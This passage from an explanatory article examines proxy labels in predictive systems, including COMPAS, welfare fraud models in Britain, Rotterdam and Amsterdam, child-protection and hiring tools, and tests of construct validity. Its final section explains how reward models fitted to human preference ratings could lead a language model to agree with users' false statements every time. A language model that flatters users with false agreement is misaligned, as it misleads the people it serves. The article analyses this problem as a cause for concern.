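| Rated low-risk by the constrained model | 607 of 621 | 614 of 623 |
| Re-arrested people whom the constrained model rated low-risk | 250 of 262 | 171 of 179 |

This is hard to defend as a correction for biased arrests. If police miss more White offenders, most label errors are missing arrests of White people, and fixing them would raise White defendants' scores. It wouldn't change the labels of 250 Black defendants with new arrests to "did not offend" unless most of those arrests were false.

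Two other parts of the argument are stronger because they don't depend on the size of the racial bias. Developers can often find several models that predict re-arrest equally well, and choosing the one with the smallest racial gap sacrifices no accuracy, even by the critics' measure. And if a judge wants to know about violence, many re-arrests are irrelevant whoever the defendant is, so predicting them less accurately may not matter. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recommend leaving drug arrests out of recidivism prediction altogether. Restricting the label to violent arrests would go further, but these are hard to predict because they are rare. In Broward County, only 20% of the people COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

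## Fraud findings, child removals and past hiring decisions as stand-ins

Welfare offices, child-protection agencies and employers also train models on their own staff's past decisions, which stand in for things that are harder to observe. An investigator's finding that a claimant broke the rules stands in for fraud, an agency's decision to take a child into care for harm to the child, and a recruiter's job offer for success at work.

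### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment arrives. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score these requests for fraud risk. Staff review high-scoring requests and decide whether to pay.

Fraud requires intent, which claim records seldom show. Coston (2026) writes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the Department for Work and Pensions labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. The department's public record of how the system works, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the target only as "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds the details. The department's fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances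 Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if a member of staff then refused the advance, but a refusal doesn't prove that the claimant meant to deceive.

The assessment covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group and how often those flags were correct. A value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Relative chance of a flag | Relative chance that a flag was correct |
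|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department accepts a disparity if both figures are above 1 or both are below 1. The model passes this test for people aged 16 to 24 but fails it for those aged 55 to 65. It flagged the older group nearly three times as often as the comparison group, although those flags were correct much less often. The department concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some ages and promised to retrain it.

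The test uses only the direction of each difference, so the results for couples also pass. But flags on couples were correct only about a quarter as often as flags on single claimants, a bigger shortfall than for people aged 55 to 65. This suggests that the model overestimates couples' risk.

Flags on non-UK nationals were correct about as often as flags on UK nationals. But because the model flagged non-UK nationals much more often, they were about 2.3 times as likely to be flagged and then approved. The harm was small for most people, as the median delay was one day. Comparing how often the flags were correct assumes that staff refuse advances fairly. If staff were quicker to doubt non-UK nationals, the extra refusals would make the model's flags look correct. Staff can't defer to the model's score because they don't know which requests it flagged and which came from a random control sample.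 But they could still share a prejudice with the people whose decisions were used to train the model.

The evidence on disability is mixed. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* concludes that the system discriminated against disabled people, older people and some nationalities. In the 2024–25 data, however, the model flagged people who reported an illness about a third as often as others. A reported illness is not the same as a legal disability, and the department couldn't test disability, race or sex directly because too few high-scoring people had answered its optional equality questions.

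The department's main defense is that the model works. Staff refused high-scoring requests at 2.9 times the rate of requests in a random sample. That ratio doesn't show how many flags are wrong. If staff refused 5% of the random sample, about 15% of flags would be correct, and if they refused 20%, 58% would be. Sir Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, writes in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026) that the department has no formal program of random checks to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that staff refused about 7,000 high-scoring requests in three years, which saved less than £5 million. The department pays about 1.4 million advances a year.

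*DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026, partly because officials had shown it that the model doesn't use nationality as a risk factor. The model nonetheless flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often, possibly because other details of a claim can act as proxy features for nationality. In September 2026, the Public Accounts Committee published a further letter on the department's assessment of the model's effectiveness.

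The department has been developing more models. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four in development or testing, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports a trial of a model that picks existing claims for review. In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, and the rates for each protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), said that no model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates.

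### Rotterdam's past investigations

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model with 315 features to rank them by risk, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some had to produce bank statements, and others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data, and analyzed them with the magazine Wired. The resulting article, *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (Pulitzer Center, 2023), reports that the training sample consisted of 12,707 people the city had already investigated.

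The label was "yes" for anyone who had broken the rules, deliberately or not. Gemeente Rotterdam, the city government, replied that recipients must report changes in their household or finances, and that it wants to find unreported changes quickly, before people receive too much or too little for too long. It also says its re-examinations are a chance to find out what support people need. For those purposes, "yes" is the correct label for an honest mistake, but it becomes misleading when officials treat a high score as a sign of fraud. People who read Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on forms, and the model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as otherwise identical people with good Dutch.

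A second problem was how the city had chosen people for the training sample. It had picked some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some in themed checks, such as one on all the men in a particular postcode. About half of the people in the training sample had broken the rules, compared with 21% of those chosen at random. Suppose that 21% of men and 21% of women break the rules, but that the city picked men at random and women from tips that are right 60% of the time. Even if every label were correct, the model would rate women as nearly three times as risky as men.

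The training data included only 52 people under 27, while a sample that matched the city's welfare population would have included about 880. If half of those 52 had broken the rules, the 95% confidence interval for young people's true rate would run from 36% to 64%, even with random sampling. Yet age influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher.

Some features also recorded caseworkers' comments poorly. The system stored any comment on certain topics as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results".

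According to the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. If random checks find a breach in 21% of cases, 1,000 investigations guided by the model would find about 315 breaches instead of 210, and about 685 people would face an investigation that found no breach.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people with money problems, among others. The city refused to release the recorded outcomes, so the journalists couldn't test whether these groups broke the rules more often.

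Rotterdam accepted the findings. It said its own tests had shown similar bias and that the language features were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background. It also said it had changed the selection of features four times before suspending the model in 2021. *Rotterdams Algoritmekader 2025-2028* (Versteeg, 2025) sets out the city's current general framework for using algorithms.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

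Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need investigation. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 features and leaving out age, gender, nationality and postcode.

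The label recorded whether a case had been "investigation worthy", and the city admitted to Lighthouse Reports that its staff's labeling was open to interpretation. Positive cases were also heavily overrepresented, making up more than half of the training data, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of cases.

This difference changes what a score means. The city investigated applications that scored above 0.56. If a model is calibrated to data in which half the cases are positive, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, and they otherwise resemble the positive training cases, correcting for the lower rate multiplies the odds by 0.07/0.93. This gives odds of 0.096 to 1, or a probability of about 9%. About nine in ten applicants just above the threshold would then be flagged wrongly.

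Whether the model was biased depended on the measure. These are results for the original version.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who didn't need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

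The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. The figures imply that the labels marked 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants as worth investigating. If investigators had judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of that gap would be label bias, and every measure except the first, which ignores outcomes, would be wrong.

The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

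To correct the model, data scientists reweighted the training cases. Among positive cases, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among negative cases they did the reverse. This almost removed the difference in wrong flags by nationality but widened the gap between parents and other applicants.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. The number of investigations rose, but the share that proved justified hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

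Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but the cause of the reversed bias is unclear. The reweighting had corrected the pattern in one set of past cases without measuring how biased the labels were, so it might not have worked for new applicants. Lighthouse Reports also notes that the city ran the tests on its own data and couldn't fully reproduce its earlier figures.

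City officials had presented Smart Check as an experiment that they would stop if it failed, and they did. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes welfare recipients, had objected to running the experiment at all. In March 2022 it argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better labels wouldn't have resolved.

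### Child removals as a stand-in for harm

Child-protection agencies need to know which children are in danger. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff consult the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when deciding which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Removal depends partly on the danger to the child, but also on who reports the family, what investigators see, and what the agency and the courts decide.

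Suppose that 5% of the children in each of two groups are in serious danger. Families in group A seldom deal with public services, and the authorities remove 40% of the endangered children and 0.5% of the others. Families in group B regularly deal with clinics and welfare offices, and the authorities remove 60% of the endangered children and 2% of the others. By the misclassification formula, the removal rate is 2.5% in group A and 4.9% in group B. As with unequal detection of offenses, a model that predicted the records perfectly would rate group B as about twice as risky. Coston notes that child-welfare algorithms have raised the question of whether they simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

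A screening tool can also make its predictions come true. Suppose a tool gives high scores to 500 of 1,000 reports at random. Staff investigate only those 500 and remove the child in 50 cases. All 50 removals then come from high-scoring reports, and the tool has an AUC of 0.76 for removal, even though its scores contain no information. In practice, staff follow a tool less strictly, which makes the effect smaller, but an agency can't rule it out by checking the tool's predictions against actual removals.

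Hospital injury records can be used to check the scores against data from outside the agency. If children with high scores later have more injuries, the scores probably contain some information about danger. The check is incomplete, because many injuries are accidents, much neglect never leads to a hospital visit, and removing a child may prevent the injury that would have confirmed the score. An overall correlation could also exist even if the scores are less accurate for one group. A stronger test would compare injury rates across groups among children with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness across groups among patients with the same cost-based health score. If children in group B were injured less often than children in group A with the same score, the tool would probably be overstating the danger in group B.

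### Past selections and job performance

An employer wants to know who will do a job well, and a medical school wants to know who will succeed on its course. Past selections are convenient labels because every applicant was either accepted or rejected, but they record the selectors' opinions of the applicants.

Coston describes two well-known failures. St George's, a London medical school, trained an admissions algorithm on its earlier decisions, and the algorithm learned to screen out women and racial minorities. The school stopped using it. Amazon's recruiting tool penalized applicants from women's colleges.

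Accuracy tests can't detect bias in past hiring decisions when those decisions are also the label. Suppose 200 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 female applicants would do a job well, and that recruiters hired 160 of the men and 80 of the women. A model that reproduced all of those decisions would be 100% accurate against its label. Removing applicants' sex from the features would still leave proxies for it, such as the name of a women's college.

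Supervisors' ratings come closer to performance, but they measure a supervisor's opinion of a worker. One error that personnel psychologists identify is leniency, a tendency to rate everyone highly. If one supervisor gives an average of 4.2 out of 5 and another gives 3.4 to an equally good team, and most of the women work for the second, a model trained on the ratings will learn to predict worse performance for women. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting each supervisor's average, but that would also erase any real difference between the teams' average performance. Another error is the halo effect, in which a supervisor's general impression of a worker influences ratings of separate qualities, so that a likable worker also gets high marks for accuracy. When this happens, ratings on five scales may mostly reflect one overall impression.

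A second rater can help to reveal errors that are particular to one supervisor, but not a prejudice that both raters share.

Length of employment is easy to record and seems objective, but it depends on pay, commuting, family duties and other job offers as well as on performance. A worker who leaves after six months for a better job gets the same label as one who was fired then. If colleagues harass women until they quit, a model trained on length of employment will learn to score female applicants lower, so the company's failure to stop the harassment will count against those applicants.

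### Which gaps could be measured

Rotterdam's random checks made it possible to measure how unusual its training sample was, and public statistics on welfare recipients showed that young people were missing from it. Amsterdam could measure its caseworkers' bias, but only by comparing their decisions with its own investigators' findings. In Britain, the control sample could show how often staff refuse ordinary requests if the department published the rate.

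None of the three welfare systems measured what share of its positive labels reflected fraud rather than honest error. A welfare office could estimate this by having two reviewers independently read a random sample of positive cases and judge whether each person meant to deceive.

The gap between the label and what it stands in for is harder to measure for child removals, because no single record covers all harm to children. Hospital injury records, for example, cover only part of it. In hiring, the labels are also selective, because the employer has no performance records for the people it rejected.

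## Testing whether a model measures what it is meant to measure

Health need and job performance are constructs, so nobody can look up the true values and compare them with a model's scores. Psychologists have the same difficulty with intelligence and depression, and they developed ways to judge a measure from indirect evidence. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described construct validity in 1955, and Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske described discriminant validity in 1959. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied these ideas to predictive systems in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many of the harms studied in algorithmic fairness research come from a mismatch between a construct and what developers measured in its place.

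### Kinds of evidence

The imaginary hospital, which uses emergency admissions as its proxy target for need, could collect six kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What it concerns | A check at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Whether the label covers every important part of the construct | List the parts of need with nurses and patients, and mark which ones lead to an admission |
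| Convergent validity | Whether the score agrees with other measures of the construct | Compare scores with nurses' own assessments of 300 patients |
| Discriminant validity | Whether the score captures something it shouldn't | Test whether it predicts how near patients live better than it predicts admissions |
| Predictive validity | Whether the score predicts other events that the construct should lead to | See whether high scorers more often die or enter a nursing home |
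| Reliability | Whether repeated measurements agree | Extract and score the same patients' records twice |
| Consequences of use | What happens when people act on the score | Use the score in half of the clinics, chosen at random, and compare patients' health |

Checking content validity takes judgment more than statistics. One of Jacobs and Wallach's examples is EVAAS, a system that many American school districts use to rate teachers. It infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. A teacher who persuades a student not to drop out gets no credit unless the student's scores rise, and more test data wouldn't change that.

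Convergent evidence can mislead when two measures share a flaw. Medical costs and diagnosed conditions, for example, agree partly because both depend on seeing a doctor. Campbell and Fiske's solution, which Coston summarizes, is to measure several traits by several methods. Suppose nurses' ratings of patients' frailty correlate at 0.7 with their ratings of how cooperative the patients are, but at only 0.3 with a timed walking test. The frailty ratings would then mostly reflect the nurses' general impressions of their patients.

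*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, defines predictive validity as how well a measurement predicts other observable properties related to the construct. This differs from accuracy on a test set, which compares the score with the label used in training. The paper also lists hypothesis validity, meaning that measurements support what people already know. If the hospital's scores implied that need falls after the age of 80, for example, the analysts should suspect the scores.

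A measure needs to be reliable, but a reliable measure can still be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of height. If a ruler's errors are random, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men more than women, and asking the same man ten times would only produce the same exaggeration. Jacobs and Wallach also cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit. The benefit system measured claimants' income over a rolling month, so someone with a monthly wage of £1,000, paid on March 30 and April 29, could appear to have earned £2,000 in one month and lose benefits. Every payment record was correct, and repeating the calculation would give the same wrong answer.

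An unreliable score can't be very valid. If its errors are random, its correlation with the construct can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two repeated measurements. When two runs of a model on the same people correlate at 0.5, the limit is √0.5, or about 0.71. Averaging four runs would raise the reliability to 0.8 and the limit to 0.89, but the score might still measure the wrong thing.

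Assessing a model's consequences requires studying what people do with its scores. Liu and colleagues report that in a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out had little or no effect. In an earlier trial of a tool that recommended programs for unemployed people, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations, so even excellent ones could have had little effect.

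### A test for discriminant validity

Discriminant validity is hard to judge from correlations alone. Race may be related to need or school success because of past inequality, so even a valid score may predict race to some extent. Coston therefore proposes a five-step test with a relative standard, under which a model fails if it predicts an impermissible outcome at least as well as a permissible one.

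1. Name one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and an impermissible outcome that the model shouldn't be predicting. The impermissible outcome can be a protected attribute or, for a depression test, a different condition such as anxiety.
2. Set aside some of the data to recalibrate the score separately for each outcome. This means fitting a curve that converts the score into the probability of that outcome, a method called Platt scaling.
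3. On the remaining data, calculate a loss for each person and outcome. A common choice is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
4. Compare the losses within each person. With one permissible outcome, test whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the larger loss. With several, rank the losses for each person and compare the impermissible outcome's average rank with the ranks that random shuffling would produce.
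5. Declare discriminant validity only if the permissible outcomes have lower losses by more than chance would explain. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

For example, suppose a law student is white and has above-median grades. If the recalibrated score gives a 60% chance of such grades and a 97% chance that the student is white, the loss is 0.51 for grades and 0.03 for race. The score therefore predicts this student's race better than it predicts their grades.

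Coston tried the test on American law school data. The model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible ones were gender and race, with race recorded only as white or non-white.

| Outcome | AUC of the model's score |
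|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 |
| Final grades | 0.65 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 |
| Race | 0.89 |
| Gender | 0.50 |

The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 46% of students and the best-predicted for 2%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Training the model on bar passage instead of grades gave a similar AUC for race, 0.90.

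Coston also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to predict race from the first network's internal data, and the first is trained to prevent this. This reduced the AUC for race to 0.64. The model still failed Coston's test, even though the score's correlation with race fell below its correlation with each permissible outcome. An auditor who checked only correlations might therefore have approved the model.

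### Why recalibration changes the verdict

Without the second step, recalibration, both the original law school model and the adversarial model would have passed the test for race. Half the students have above-median grades, so the raw scores center on 50%. But 93% of the students in the data are white, so a score near 50% is a poor estimate of the chance that a student is white, even if the scores rank students by race very well. Recalibration corrects the level of the scores without removing the information they contain.

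Recalibration doesn't fully remove the effect of how common each outcome is, although Coston intends it to. If a score contained no information, recalibration would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of having above-median grades. The loss for race would then be 0.07 for every white student, while the loss for grades would be 0.69. Race would therefore be the best-predicted outcome for about 93% of students.

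Another check in Coston's paper shows the same effect. The impermissible outcome was a family income in the top category, which about 8% of applicants had. The score barely predicted income, with an AUC of 0.54, but the loss was lower for income than for grades in 92% of cases, and the model failed the test.

The figure of 91% is therefore weak evidence about race. The AUC is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, and it is much higher for race (0.89) than for first-year grades (0.63). However, the version of the data that Coston used is missing some students, particularly non-white ones, which weakens the comparison. An auditor could improve the test by measuring how far each loss falls below the loss from giving everyone the same probability.

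### The inconclusive result for COMPAS

Coston then tested COMPAS, the courtroom risk tool, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. The impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. The AUCs were similar, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race.

COMPAS did not pass the test of discriminant validity for either age or race. For age, it failed by a wide margin, with or without recalibration. A simple model that Coston trained on re-arrests had the same result, so the problem isn't limited to COMPAS. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the stricter of the two limits, 0.025. The limit for a single test would have been 0.05, but testing two outcomes gives two chances of a false pass. The narrow margin is a reason not to rely on the race result, and so is a table in the paper's appendix that lists the same comparison as a pass with a p-value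 near zero.

The age result may also be partly due to the test comparing losses, which favors the rarer outcome. More than 40% of defendants were re-arrested, whereas fewer than a third were under 25, since the share was only a third even among the tenth with the highest scores. An auditor could test whether COMPAS does more than identify young defendants by checking how well it predicts re-arrest among people of the same age.

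COMPAS would have passed the test if the p-value for race had been 0.024, but re-arrest would have been no better a measure of offending. Coston stresses that passing doesn't show that the permissible outcome is a good proxy, that the model is fair or that it's ready for use. The COMPAS outcomes are also selective labels, because the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

If a model fails the test, Coston recommends first collecting more evaluation data, because the sample may have been too small. If the model fails again, its developers should reconsider the target and whether to predict it at all. Adjusting the model repeatedly until it passes would make the test meaningless.

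### Assuming a gap and calculating its effect

When nobody can observe the intended outcome, analysts can use sensitivity analysis, in which they assume a limit on how far the label departs from that outcome and calculate which results are still possible. One example is the calculation of how many hidden reoffenders would change the findings about COMPAS. *Ground(less) Truth* provides causal models of proxy labels that analysts can use for the same purpose.

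*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a general method for calculating how much a fault in the data could change a fairness measure. An analyst draws a diagram of which variables affect which, sets a limit on how large the fault could be, and adds any other known constraints, such as errors going in only one direction. Software then searches for the smallest and largest values of the measure that fit the data and these assumptions. The method needs only each person's group, label and prediction, so an outside auditor can use it without the model's features.

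The model chose 150 of the hospital's 1,000 test patients, including 60 of the 100 with an admission on file. Suppose that all 100 needed care, and that some of the other 900 did too.

| Measure | From the labels | Up to 20 hidden cases | Up to 50 hidden cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients chosen | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Share of chosen patients who needed care | 40% | 40% to 53% | 40% to 73% |
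| Share of patients in need whom the model missed | 40% | 33% to 50% | 27% to 60% |

The ranges are wide because the hidden cases could all be among the chosen patients or all among the rest. If two groups of 1,000 patients both had these results, their error rates measured from the labels would be equal. But with up to 20 hidden cases in each group, the true miss rates could differ by up to 17 percentage points in either direction.

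Fawkes and colleagues applied their method to 14 datasets commonly used in fairness research. They found that realistic faults often made the possible range of a fairness measure too wide to be informative. The most robust check was comparing the share of each group selected. The most fragile was predictive parity, which compares how often a positive prediction is correct in each group. Selection rates don't show whether the model selected the right people, however, so their robustness doesn't make them the better measure.

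All of the datasets had at least one of three faults, and about 60% had all three. The faults were proxy labels, unrepresentative selection, and outcomes affected by the institution's own policies. For example, a bank can make some borrowers more likely to default by charging them higher interest. A fairness test on the same records would attribute the extra defaults to the borrowers rather than to the interest rate.

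### Correcting an average with a small verified sample

Analysts can replace some of these assumptions with data if they can observe the intended outcome for a small random sample. Suppose the hospital's files show an admission for 10% of its 10,000 patients in one year, and nurses visit 400 patients chosen at random. The nurses find that 56 needed care, of whom 36 had an admission on file and 20 did not.

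The visits alone give an estimate of 56/400 = 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 17%. The hospital can get a more precise answer by using the files as well:

corrected rate = average label for everyone + average of (verified outcome − label) in the sample

The label missed 20 of the 400 patients, or 5%, so the corrected rate is 10% + 5% = 15%, with an interval from about 13% to 17%. This interval is narrower than one based on the visits alone because the files already give the admission rate for everyone, so the nurses' sample has to estimate only the difference between admissions and need. An estimate from visits alone would need about 1,000 patients to be as precise.

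Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference when the easier-to-collect measurement is a model's prediction. The Meta software that Darmon and colleagues describe includes it.

Each group needs its own correction, as it does when correcting for known error rates. Suppose 80 of the 400 patients were rural, and all 20 hidden cases were among them. If the recorded admission rate is 10% for both rural and town patients, the corrected rate is 35% for rural patients and still 10% for town patients. The rural estimate is much less certain, with an interval from about 26% to 44%, because it is based on 80 visits.

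Darmon and colleagues warn that if the verified cases are unrepresentative, such as posts that users have already flagged, the correction can leave the error in place or make it worse. They also prove that correcting an already adequate proxy increases the average squared error, because the small sample adds noise.

Correcting an average doesn't correct the ranking of individuals. The hospital would know that about a third of its rural patients need care, but not which ones. When a proxy ranks people badly, Darmon and colleagues recommend replacing the proxy or retraining the model. In two of the six uses at Meta that they describe, every candidate proxy was rejected.

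### Attributes that the input may not contain

A better label can't help if the features contain no information about the construct. This may be true when developers try to infer character from a face or personality from a short video. High accuracy doesn't show that the features contain this information, because the model may have found something else that separates the training cases.

Suppose a developer wants to detect criminality and trains a model on police photographs of convicted people and portraits from company websites. The model could separate the two sets almost perfectly by lighting, clothing and smiles, and it would do equally well on test pictures from the same sources. An auditor could photograph both groups in the same room, with the same clothes and expression, and test the model again. Even if some accuracy remained, the model would be predicting conviction, which is also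 a stand-in for criminal conduct.

If the labels for an emotion recognition model come from people who looked at a face and named an emotion, a model that reproduces them has learned how observers interpret expressions. A waiter who smiles at a rude customer may get the label "happy" from every annotator while feeling angry. A test of convergent validity would compare the model's output with what the people observed privately reported feeling at the time. The law restricts some uses of these inferences, as described below.

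Psychologists commonly use questionnaires to measure the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Some companies sell software that scores such traits from job interviews. MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* describes how the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested two of these products by applying for an invented office job.

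In a phone interview with Curious Thing's software, Schellmann first answered normally and scored 8.5 out of 9 for English competence. She then answered the same questions by reading a German Wikipedia article aloud and scored 6 out of 9, and she scored 6 again when she repeated this. The score was reliable in that small test, but it can hardly have measured her English. The company's cofounder replied that this was the first time anyone had tested the system in German and that the result was valuable for its research.

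Schellmann read the same German article to MyInterview's software, which assessed her personality and rated her a 73% match for the job. The transcript of her German was meaningless English. A psychologist working with the company said the software had inferred her traits from her voice instead of her words. Fred Oswald, a professor of organizational psychology, told MIT Technology Review that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality. Even if it were, an employer who chose the questions would have little use for a match score that stays high when the answers are irrelevant.

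Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, software that scores the Big Five personality traits from video, by changing details that have nothing to do with personality. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that an actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. Another person scored much higher on conscientiousness with a bookshelf or pictures in the background. When the journalists darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell. Changes to the sound had little effect.

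Retorio replied that such things also count in a normal job interview. That may be true, but it implies the score measures the impression a candidate makes, which is a different construct from personality. The company also told MIT Technology Review that its product is an assisting tool, not an automatic filter. The experiment used only a few people, so it shows that irrelevant details can change a score but not how much they usually do.

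Personality predictions can also be unreliable. An audit of Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict job applicants' personality, found that both were substantially unstable. When researchers gave three language models the résumés of 72 students who had also taken a Big Five personality test, the models inferred their traits poorly and agreed with one another less than chance would predict.

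Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports tests from early 2026 on two recruitment products, Talenteria and Manatal, that rate how well a candidate matches a job. This should be easier than rating personality. The campaign group sent the same CV to ten identical listings for a legal officer, and Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, the same candidate could pass or fail by chance. In Talenteria's automated video interviews for the legal job, identical scripted answers scored between 4.9 and 6.0. Manatal was more consistent in a similar CV test for a technologist job, giving eight of ten identical applications the same score.

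Both products also preferred CVs written by ChatGPT, including one that still had a placeholder for the degree. Privacy International generated those CVs from the wording of the job descriptions, so the test can't separate a preference for AI-written text from a preference for matching words. Talenteria (2026) gave the second explanation in its reply. Either would be a problem for an employer, because neither AI-written text nor matching words show that an applicant is qualified.

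Talenteria added that it had since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to GPT-5, made its scoring criteria more specific and let recruiters override scores. It also argued that qualified people may judge the same CV differently. Privacy International didn't test human recruiters, so its results don't show that the software is less consistent than they are. Talenteria could answer the main criticism by repeating the ten applications on the current version and publishing how much the scores varied. Manatal didn't reply.

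The evidence is more favorable when software asks people questions and analyzes what they write. Auburn University's *How well can an AI chatbot measure your personality?* reports that a study led by Auburn professor Jinyan Fan found a chatbot could infer personality as well as or better than traditional questionnaires. But in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, Dukanovic and Krpan (2025) found that chatbots used in real recruitment had lower predictive validity than standard tests, although the chatbots reduced people's tendency to present themselves favorably. Both findings could be correct, because a score can agree well with other measures of personality and still be worse at predicting what an employer wants to know.

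## Human ratings and benchmarks in general-purpose models

The models that hospitals and courts use each predict one outcome, whereas large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, write answers to almost any request. No existing record shows whether those answers are good, so developers ask people which answers they prefer and use the ratings as labels. Developers want answers that are helpful and true, but a rating records only whether someone approved of an answer, which makes approval a proxy target.

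### From paired comparisons to a reward score

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. They then train it to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They usually use human ratings after that, in three steps.

1. People see a request with two answers and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that fits those choices.
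3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, a standard formula links the scores to the choices. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, then

chance that a rater prefers the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Suppose a user states something false, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects the mistake. The formula fits these ratings if the reward model scores the agreeing answer about 0.41 higher. A language model trained only to maximize the score would agree every time, although 40% of raters preferred the correction. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model, which weakens the effect without reversing it. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers, but they still use the same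 labels.

### Whose text and whose ratings

Auditors can seldom compare the languages and people in a model's training text with the model's users and their languages. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that developers often don't disclose the mix of training data, even when anyone can download the finished model.

Raters are easier to study. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own requests, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated answers from up to four models at a time on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The 21 models date from 2023 and are obsolete, but the results still show that a model's ranking can depend on who rates it. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than overall,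 and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

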